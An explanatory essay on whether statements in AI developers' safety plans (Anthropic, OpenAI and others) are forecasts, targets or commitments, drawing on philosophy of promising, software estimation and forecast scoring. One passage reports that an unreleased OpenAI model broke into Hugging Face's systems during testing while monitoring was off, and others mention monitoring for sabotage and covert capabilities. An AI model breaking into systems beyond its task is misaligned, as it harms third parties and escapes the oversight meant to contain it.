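# Forecasts, Targets and Commitments in AI Developers' Safety Plans

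## What AI developers' safety plans are and why their statements get misread

AI developers publish safety plans that describe the dangerous things their models may soon be able to do, the safeguards the developers hope to have ready, and the steps they promise to take. Suppose a developer writes, "We will have automated misuse detection by 1 January." A reader could take this as a forecast, meaning that the company thinks the system will probably be running by then. It could also be a target, which the engineers are working towards but could miss without wronging anyone. Or it could be a commitment, in which case people who relied on it have grounds to complain if the company misses the date. The word "will" fits all three readings, and nothing else in the sentence shows which one the developer meant.

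Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has set itself a similar goal. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, includes "Fully automated attack investigations", dated 1 January 2027. Anthropic writes there that it believes it can build a system to investigate misuse "with minimal or no human involvement", beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The word "Target" appears beside the date, so the date's status is mostly clear to anyone who reads the roadmap itself. People who see the goal in a headline or on a slide may see the date without that label.

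### Who writes the plans and who reads them

Companies write these plans themselves. Anthropic's main plan is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

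A safety plan helps staff settle priorities. Much safety work needs several departments at once and competes with products for people and money. Anthropic hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function", because a visible deadline makes the work harder to put off. An ambitious goal serves that purpose even if the company sometimes misses it.

Customers read the same pages to learn how well the company guards the product and what they will be able to do with it. Anthropic filters requests that bear on chemical and biological weapons and exempts some trusted users from the filters, so the wording matters in practice to a laboratory that works on pathogens. Investors look for cost and delay. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that new monitoring for its most capable models required roughly 20 per cent extra computing power, and it paused about two weeks of training work, as Constantin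 reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Regulators, journalists, campaigners and academics compare a company's safety plan with its conduct. In California, regulators have statutory authority to do so. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, with a separate category for safety frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade in that category, a B-minus.

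Careful readers interpret the invented sentence differently because they use it for different purposes. An engineer at the company reads it as a target. An investor wants to know what will probably happen and reads it as a forecast. A regulator or campaigner wants something to hold the company to and reads it as a commitment.

### The parts of a plan

Most plans have six parts: threats, capability thresholds, evaluations, mitigations, governance and revision. Nearly every developer covers biological weapons, so they are a good example of how the parts fit together.

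A threat is a path by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and finds that the three most common threats are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a threat calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

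Evaluations test how close a model is to the risk threshold. Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, helped novices and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Mitigations lower the risk. For this threat, Anthropic lists filters, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls intended partly to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

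Governance provisions set out who makes decisions and who checks that the policy is followed. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year. The reviewers assess whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Finally, revision provisions set out how the company may change the document.

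Developers have adopted these parts unevenly, by METR's count. All twelve policies had safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine had capability thresholds, and only eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

METR also uses stronger terms for some parts than for others, calling the provisions on halting "commitments" but those on accountability, updating and thorough testing "intentions". Readers can easily miss the distinction when a document presents both in the same typeface and first person plural.

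### The if-then structure

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a mitigation. For example, a company might commit that if its tests show a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably block such help. The commitment sets no date and doesn't require the company to predict when, or whether, a model will reach the threshold. If none does, the company doesn't have to do anything further. The "if" half is therefore not a forecast, although readers can easily mistake a list of alarming thresholds for one.

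OpenAI's framework has this form at two capability levels. The company commits not to release a model with "High" capability in a tracked area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The upper condition was met in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger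 safeguards.

The case also shows how an if-then commitment can be weak: the developer may not have specified its response, or may be rewriting the commitment when the condition is met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. On the day OpenAI published the preliminary evidence about Astra, it also said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

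A company also cannot respond to an ability it has failed to notice. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose account Constantin relays.

### Framework, system card, risk report, roadmap

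The term "safety plan" covers several kinds of document, and much misreading starts when a sentence from one document is treated as part of another. Anthropic is the easiest example to use because it publishes four kinds.

The safety framework (at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy) sets the standing rules: thresholds, procedures, and who decides what. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how it did in tests. A risk report covers the company's models together. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, including certain models that it uses only internally, and explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The report's conclusions are largely judgements of probability. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the argument about misaligned models rests on numbered claims, one of which is that the models "are unlikely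 to have strong covert capabilities". The roadmap sets goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic says these "are not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade itself.

These categories still overlap, because a description of a current safeguard can carry a modest promise about the future. In its policy, Anthropic commits either to keep to a risk report's descriptions of existing safeguards or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. Readers could not learn of this promise from the description alone.

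A table in the Responsible Scaling Policy is even harder to interpret. One column lists Anthropic's own plans for each threshold, including "eyes on everything", a system of central records that AI searches for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic writes in the table that it will achieve this, and a footnote describes the whole column as a summary of "commitments". In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says it expects to achieve its company plans whatever its competitors do. The roadmap lists the same item as a target for 1 January 2027.

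Anthropic describes the same piece of work as a commitment, a forecast and a target on different pages. Anthropic also tells readers in the footnote to treat the column as an overview and not as a source of additional plans. On that reading, the roadmap's weaker wording applies, but readers need both the footnote and a second document to work that out.

OpenAI divides its material differently. Alongside the Preparedness Framework, it has a *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers, incident-reporting rules and procedure for changes, so anyone who wants to know what OpenAI has promised needs to read both.

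### The current documents

| Developer | Safety framework | Version and date | Companion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Frontier Safety Roadmap (goals as of 19 October 2026); Risk Report (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, as of December 2025 | |
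| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 | |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from METR's comparison and are less certain. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that all five companies had been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also reported that Meta had provisions on loss of control, a threat METR had not found in Meta's framework seven months earlier, so Meta has probably revised its text. According to the institute, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a framework.

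The version of a safety plan matters because the wording changes quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 text opens by describing "our voluntary framework". That framework does contain commitments, for example on governance, but a reader who remembers the old opening will expect more from the new document than Anthropic now offers.

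### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Safety plans of this kind are only three years old. Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the history on its site (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. By then, governments had also adopted the idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. In response, Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses additional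 or different legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

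## How forecasts, targets and commitments differ

A developer might write "We will have automated misuse detection by 1 January" and have no such system when that date arrives. What has gone wrong, and what the company now owes to whom, depends on whether the statement was a forecast, a target or a commitment.

A forecast is a statement of what its author believes will happen, with some probability. A target is a result its author is trying to reach, often by a set date, but has not promised to reach. A commitment is an obligation its author takes on to others, who may complain if the author does not meet it.

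| Question | Forecast | Target | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it succeed? | Events turn out as the author expected | The author reaches the result, by the date if there is one | The author does what it undertook to do |
| What has gone wrong when it fails? | The author's belief was wrong, or something unlikely happened | Effort, resources or luck fell short, or the author aimed too high | The author broke its word, unless it has a good excuse |
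| What does the author then owe, and to whom? | An honest correction, to anyone who used the forecast | An honest account of the miss, to anyone who heard of the target | Late performance, or an explanation and a remedy, to those who received the commitment |
| Who may change it? | The author, as soon as the evidence changes | The author, for any good reason, if it tells those who heard of the target | Those who received it, by releasing the author; the author alone only where the terms allow |

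One missed forecast is little evidence of poor forecasting if it came with a probability. A company that gives each of its projects an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time should expect one in five to be late, so readers need to see many of its forecasts to judge how good they are.

Forecasts and commitments differ even more in how they can be changed. A forecaster who learns that the lead engineer has resigned should revise the date at once, because leaving it unchanged would mislead readers. A company that has promised the same date is still bound by its promise after announcing that it now expects to be late, because the announcement is only a new forecast.

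A team can have a target, a forecast and a commitment for the same piece of work, each with its own date. Engineers might aim to finish by 1 December, think they have a 60 per cent chance of finishing by 1 January, and promise customers the work by 1 March. These dates are consistent, but an outsider who sees only one has to guess which kind it is.

### Direction of fit

English uses the same future tense for all three, so grammar does little to distinguish them. "I'm going to miss the train" could come from someone stuck on a late bus or from someone who has decided to stay for the end of a film. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) treated both sorts of remark as predictions in a broad sense and distinguished them by the justification, if any, that the speaker gives. The bus passenger can cite evidence that the bus is late, while the film-goer can give a reason for acting, that the ending is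 worth seeing. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains the test, people express an intention, rather than merely predict, when it makes sense to ask them "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting.

Asking "Why?" also helps classify the developer's sentence. The answer "Because the prototype runs and we have about six weeks of work left" gives evidence, which suggests a forecast. "Because we need it before the next model comes out" gives a reason for acting, which suggests a target or a commitment. Anscombe also distinguished two ways an expression of intention can turn out false. The speaker may be lying about the intention, or may have it and not carry it out. Someone who accuses a company of dishonesty over a missed date therefore needs evidence, beyond the missed date itself, that the company lied about its intention.

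Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* retells Anscombe's best-known illustration, in which a man takes his wife's shopping list to the supermarket to buy beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases match his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list match the purchases. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing "bacon" to "pork chops". The shopper can't correct his by changing his list, because he still wouldn't have the bacon his wife asked for.

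Forecasts differ from targets and commitments in what Searle calls direction of fit. A statement or prediction has a word-to-world fit because its words must match the world, whereas an order or promise has a world-to-word fit because someone must change the world to match the words. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong should therefore revise the forecast. A company that misses a target or breaks a commitment has fallen short in what it did, and it can't fix that by changing the text.

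Direction of fit separates forecasts from targets and commitments, but it can't separate targets from commitments, since both call for a change in the world. Searle had a similar problem with requests and promises, which also share a world-to-word fit. He wanted to put them in one class but couldn't, because a speaker makes a request to get the hearer to act, while a promise puts the speaker under an obligation. A target differs from a commitment because it creates no such obligation.

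### What a promise adds

Austin (1962) argued in *How to Do Things with Words* that people perform acts by speaking, and promising was among his main examples. He noted that when a promise goes wrong, people call it void, made in bad faith, or not implemented, rather than false.

Searle built on this work. In Searle's scheme, a person who asserts or predicts something vouches for its truth, while a person who promises commits to a future action. Promising also expresses an intention to act, even when the speaker has none, so a developer that never meant to keep a commitment has still made one. Searle also warns that verbs are a good but imperfect guide to what a speaker is doing. People can announce an order, a promise or a report, so readers learn little about a passage from the word "announce" alone.

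Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out the main answers. Some hold that people simply have the power to bind themselves. Joseph Raz thinks this power is valuable because it makes cooperation possible, while David Owens thinks it is valuable because it gives the promisee, the person who receives the promise, authority over what the promisor does. John Rawls argued that the duty comes from a fair social practice, and that someone who enjoys the benefits of promising but ignores its rules is free-riding.

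Thomas Scanlon's account is based on expectations. Suppose a speaker deliberately leads a listener to expect that the speaker will do something, knows the listener wants to be sure of it, and intends to provide that assurance. If both of them understand all this, the speaker must do it unless the listener agrees otherwise or there is some special justification for not doing it.

Critics of Rawls's account say that it misidentifies who is wronged, because a broken promise seems to wrong the promisee rather than everybody who takes part in the practice. Ronquist argues in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* that this criticism fails. Scanlon's account faces a different objection. If the duty to keep a promise rests on expectations, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one seems to owe nothing, which is hard to accept. Likewise, the more commitments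 a developer broke, the less its later ones would bind it.

Ronquist starts from the ordinary understanding of promises, in which the promisor owes the act to the promisee, and only the promisee can release the promisor. Stephen Darwall holds that a promise exists only if its recipient accepts it or at least doesn't reject it, which makes it hard to identify the promisee of a safety plan, since most of the people it might protect have never read one. But Hallie Liberto argues that a promisor can be bound before the promisee has heard of the promise, or even before anyone knows who the promisee will be. Kyle Fruh thinks oaths bind people without being owed to anyone in particular.

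A public commitment makes sense on either of these views, and some people have an especially strong claim under it, such as customers who bought the product because of it. But nobody can release the developer from it on behalf of the whole public. A developer that may need to change a commitment should therefore include the conditions for changing it from the start.

### Intentions, plans, estimates, recommendations and conditions

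Several other kinds of statement resemble these three, including statements of intention. An intention is a state of mind that a person can have without telling anybody or doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to review a book but hasn't opened it. Michael Bratman and others have stressed that intending involves a kind of commitment, because a person who intends to act has settled on acting and doesn't merely want to. But that decision is private, and the person owes nobody the act. A company that writes "we intend to publish the results" should be sincere, but it may change its mind. By the four questions, its statement is closest to a target.

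A plan sets out the steps towards a result. It may contain a forecast of how long each step will take, a target for the finish and a promise to a supplier. An estimate is a forecast of a quantity, usually time or cost. *Estimates, Targets, and Commitments*, a set of project-management notes, sensibly argues for keeping estimating separate from planning, because people who estimate shouldn't want any particular answer, while planners rightly work towards one.

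Recommendations are attempts to get other people to act, and Searle puts advice in the same class as requests and orders. The recommendation "Developers should protect model weights from theft by governments" places no obligation on the company that writes it. A company that ignores its own advice may be hypocritical, but it hasn't broken a promise.

Forecasts, targets and commitments can all be conditional, applying only if a stated condition is met. The if-then commitments in safety frameworks are conditional commitments, whereas "If a model crosses the threshold, we expect a three-month delay" is a conditional forecast.

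### The same distinction in software projects

Software managers arrived at the same three categories because they kept missing deadlines. In *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art*, McConnell defines an estimate as a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target is "a statement of a desirable business objective", such as having a version ready to show at a trade fair in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver defined functions at a specific level of quality by a certain date. McConnell notes that a target may be desirable or even mandatory without being achievable, and that a commitment need not match the estimate.

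In Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing*, the author asks his daughter when she will be ready to leave swimming practice, and she says 5:15. If he had told her that he would drive off without her if she was late, she might have said 5:25, to allow for a queue at the showers or a practice that ran over. Her estimate would still have been 5:15, but she would have added a margin before committing.

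Companies often mistake estimates for commitments. On the podcast Software Engineering Radio, McConnell described a typical conversation in which managers ask how long the staff "estimate" a job will take. The staff roughly predict that it will take until 15 January, and don't notice that the managers treat the date as a commitment from then on. Often the managers had a target in mind before they asked.

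Estimates are supposed to help a company decide whether it can meet a target before it promises to do so. If the staff call the target date an estimate, they skip this check, and the company may promise something it can't deliver. *Software Estimates are not Targets* (CodeAhoy, 2016) gives a programmer's account of committing to imposed deadlines this way. Even when the product was on time, the team was overworked, the quality was low, and the code was full of shortcuts that someone would have to fix later.

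Padding every estimate is a poor defence because staff who have five days for a four-day job tend to use all five (Parkinson's law). Construx (2023), McConnell's consulting firm, takes this concern seriously but thinks managers should address it through better project control and keep estimates unbiased.

Revisions can also be mistaken for missed estimates. McConnell has often seen teams estimate a job at 1,000 days of work and finish it in 1,200 after everyone, managers included, had agreed to additions. Because nobody added up the effect of those changes, the team seemed to have missed its estimate. He repeats a story, which he admits may be a legend, that Bill Gates asked for one-page project reports showing the original schedule, the current one and the reasons for the difference. A reader of such a report could tell an honest revision from a missed deadline.

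McConnell reports "huge value" from keeping the terms straight. His evidence is his experience as a consultant rather than a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is plausible and applies beyond software. Readers of safety plans could borrow two questions from the checklist in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*. Is a single date presented as an estimate really a target? If it is an estimate, what is its probability?

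McConnell's definition of a commitment is too narrow for safety plans because it covers only delivering a product by a date. A developer may also commit not to do something, such as release a dangerous model, without setting any date.

### Forecasting one's own conduct

Forecasts are harder to classify when authors predict their own actions. Anscombe's *Intention* ends with cases in which "I am not going to" expresses an intention and "I am going to" expresses a belief, and considers how one person might say both. For example, a smoker on the way to a wedding may have decided not to smoke there but remember smoking at the last three weddings. The smoker can sincerely report the decision and also sincerely predict a relapse. Likewise, a company could have decided to delay any risky release but doubt that it will, knowing how it behaves when a rival is ahead.

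Accuracy is a strange test of a company's forecasts about its own actions, because the company controls the outcome. A company that forecasts it will publish a report can make the forecast true by publishing it, whereas a meteorologist can't make it rain. The company may also have no evidence for the forecast beyond its own intention, but that may not make the forecast unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on promises describes A. S. Roth's view that someone who intends to take a walk can reasonably believe they will take it without further evidence.

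A prediction of this sort can also turn into a commitment. Suppose a regulator asks a company whether it would stop training a model that showed some dangerous ability. The company replies, "We expect that we would," knowing that the regulator wants assurance and intending to give it. Under Scanlon's principle, the company now owes it to the regulator to stop training if a model shows that ability, even though it never used the word "promise". Critics, including Raz, object that accounts like Scanlon's blur the line between promising and acts such as advising or warning. But the objection has less force here because the company intended to reassure the regulator.

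A statement about one's own conduct is best read as a forecast only if its author offers evidence for it and makes clear that it is not an assurance. Readers can mistake one for the other, as they can when central banks publish the interest rates they expect to set. A developer can avoid some of this confusion by stating separately what it has decided to do and how likely it thinks it is to do it.

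### Promising to try

A company that says "We will make every effort to have automated misuse detection by 1 January" has committed to making the effort, and its target is to have the system by that date. If it works hard and finishes in March, it has missed the target but kept the commitment. If it does nothing until 31 December and then buys a finished system from another firm, it has met the target, but people who were counting on months of work may still feel that it broke its word. The statement wouldn't count as a commitment under McConnell's definition, because the company hasn't promised to deliver anything, but it would under Searle's, because a speaker can undertake to try.

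Trying requires more than intending, as the unopened book shows. Anscombe's account of acting for a purpose suggests a stricter minimum, because people who do one thing to bring about another can't also accept that the first won't produce the second. If a company assigns two engineers to a job that its managers agree two engineers can't finish, the company isn't trying to finish it, even if the engineers work hard, and has broken its promise before the date arrives.

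Promises to try are easy to make and hard to check, because outsiders will rarely know what the managers believed. A company can make such a promise easier to check by specifying the effort, such as the number of staff, the budget or the month by which it will run a first test. Each of these is then an ordinary commitment, and outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

### Promises the maker can revoke

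Some promises allow the promisor to withdraw them whenever it likes. The argument that these are not promises goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. Hobbes had in mind promises that people make to themselves, but his reasoning also applies to a company that promises the public something and keeps the power to release itself. Because the company can cancel the promise whenever it prefers to do something else, nothing it does would count as a breach, and an obligation has to be possible to breach. Owens's account leads to the same conclusion, since a promisee who can't insist on anything has gained no authority over the promisor.

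Some philosophers who defend promises to oneself, such as Alida Liberman, answer Hobbes by arguing that certain vows can't be revoked. That doesn't help a company that has expressly kept the right to revoke. The best reply for a company concerns the procedure for revoking. Suppose it can withdraw its promise only by publishing a new version, giving its reasons and getting its board's approval, all before it acts. It would then commit a breach if it acted against the old version while that version was still in force. In effect, its obligation is to keep the promise or openly revise it first. That is less than most readers would infer from a flat "we will not", but people can hold the company to it.

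Supporters of this reply also say that if a developer publicly retreats, customers may leave, employees may protest, and newspapers will compare the old text with the new. Hobbes might have agreed that this matters, because he thought promises bind people through fear of the consequences of breaking them. But he also thought people needed a power able to compel them, and bad publicity is a much weaker force.

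A company that drops a popular target may badly damage its reputation without breaking an obligation or wronging anyone. The more a company stands to lose by revising a target, the more likely it is to do as it said, which is useful for forecasting its behavior but doesn't create a duty. The duty comes from the procedure, and only if the company has undertaken to follow it.

If a developer can withdraw a promise immediately and without telling anyone, the promise is only a statement of what the developer currently intends, whatever the developer calls it. A developer that must go through a public process to withdraw a promise has committed to that process, but it still only intends to do what it promised. This difference became a practical matter in 2026, when Anthropic revised its pledge to pause.

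How well a process for changing commitments protects people depends largely on its timing. If a developer can publish a change on the day it releases a model, outsiders learn of it too late to object. They have time to respond while the old commitment still holds if the change takes effect only after 60 days or doesn't apply to models the developer has already trained.

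## Forecasts in safety plans

A forecast is judged by its accuracy, so it has to be specific enough to check. It needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. A developer's forecast with all four parts might read, "We see a 70 per cent chance that by 30 June 2027 one of our models will solve nine in ten problems on a named security test, as run by an outside laboratory." The claim "Our models will soon be very good at hacking" describes an event only vaguely and lacks the other three parts.

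Forecasts as precise as the first are uncommon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". They now collect such forecasts every month from a panel of 339 experts.

Without a resolution criterion, people can't agree on whether an event has happened. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

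Earlier that year the expert panel had given a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel's question has strict criteria, including a limit on cost, and that the answer becomes "yes" when a majority of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Much of the gap between 2026 and 2050 comes from people using the same term for different events.

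### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts at 70 per cent and seven come true. The gap is 0.3 for each of those seven and 0.7 for each of the other three. Squaring the gaps gives 0.09 and 0.49, and averaging over all ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.21.

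(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21

A developer that forecast 50 per cent for every event would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened. A developer that forecast 90 per cent for each of ten events would get the same score if seven of them happened, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that forecasters state match how often the events happen. The developer in the example is perfectly calibrated, since seven in ten of its 70 per cent forecasts came true. A second developer might give five of the same events a probability of 100 per cent and see them all happen, and give the other five 40 per cent and see two happen. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would have a better score, 0.12, because it could tell the near-certain events from the doubtful ones. Readers can take a well-calibrated developer's numbers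 at face value, but those numbers may still be uninformative.

Ten forecasts are too few for either measure. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 70 per cent chance each will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15 per cent of the time. Even people who forecast constantly take a long time to build a long record. When Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, only 69 had a clear answer. A developer that publishes two or three forecasts a year won't have a meaningful score for a long time, which is a reason to publish more.

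### Anthropic's early-2027 forecast

In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is referring to teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI.

Nobody could score Anthropic's forecast as written. It covers two different events, full automation and dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much acceleration would count as dramatic. "As soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so there is no date by which the forecast would have failed. "Plausible" could mean a probability of 10 per cent or 50 per cent.

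Anthropic has worded similar forecasts more strongly. In March 2025, it wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The page introduced a submission to the White House in which Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere in it, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

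That November the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to make the 2025 forecast checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025). It listed three things powerful AI should be able to do: automate AI research almost entirely, do the same for most scientific research that people can do remotely, and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood Research will count the forecast as false. The first ability is the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. Because Anthropic's wording ranged from "expect" to "could", Redwood Research assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 per cent, and put its own estimate at 6 per cent.

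The same criterion and deadline would work for the roadmap, but readers would still have to guess what probability Anthropic meant by "plausible". If it meant 20 per cent, its Brier score will be 0.04 if full automation of AI research doesn't arrive by July 2027 and 0.64 if it does. If it meant 50 per cent, the score will be 0.25 either way. Only Anthropic can say which probability it meant, and it should do so before the outcome is known.

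Anthropic also expects to have completed most of a short list of safety goals "by that point". It is easier to count completed goals than to judge whether AI has automated research, but the deadline for the goals is when that automation arrives, so this forecast's date is as imprecise as the first's.

### OpenAI's "near future"

OpenAI forecast a better-defined event in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), when it released the coding model in November 2025. It reported that the model fell short of its High threshold for cybersecurity but that it expected models to "cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

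OpenAI also has a procedure for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. This is a resolution criterion of sorts, although it relies on judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and recommended against classing it as High. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three of its cybersecurity tests necessary for High but not sufficient, so an outsider couldn't confirm from the scores alone that a model had reached it.

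The forecast lacks a date and a numerical probability. By September 2026 OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical, the level above High, so the forecast was right if "near future" means a year. If it means a shorter period, whether the forecast was right depends on earlier models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, over which OpenAI and its critics have disagreed. If OpenAI had written "80 per cent within a year", the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.04.

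It would also have deserved more credit, because the evidence at the time was mixed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed simulated attacks that OpenAI's earlier models had failed to complete. But Irregular, an outside testing firm, found it no better at hacking than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. It solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one.

METR made a more precise forecast in the same system card. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that further development was unlikely to raise this to 20 hours within six months. The forecast included an event, a date and a published measure, but readers would also have needed a probability for "unlikely" and a rule for handling measurement error, since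 METR's range for the model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

### A forecast with a number

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not minimal AGI arrives in time, so readers will learn little from it about Legg's accuracy, but they can already tell how likely Legg thinks the event is.

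Legg has also proposed a test for minimal AGI, which he defines as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. A system would qualify if it passed a broad set of such tasks and teams with full access to it couldn't find a weak point after months of searching. Someone would have to choose the tasks and the teams, and decide beforehand whether to count a system finished in November 2027, which would still be under examination at the deadline. A page of rules could settle these details.

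Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). If AGI takes four years, people can say that Hassabis was wrong but not how wrong, because "expects" could mean that he was 55 per cent sure or 95 per cent sure.

### How the forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The comparison also included Todd's own forecasts, some made as a member of the expert panel. For most questions, Todd compared a group's central estimate with the actual figure.

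| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
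| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize class | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

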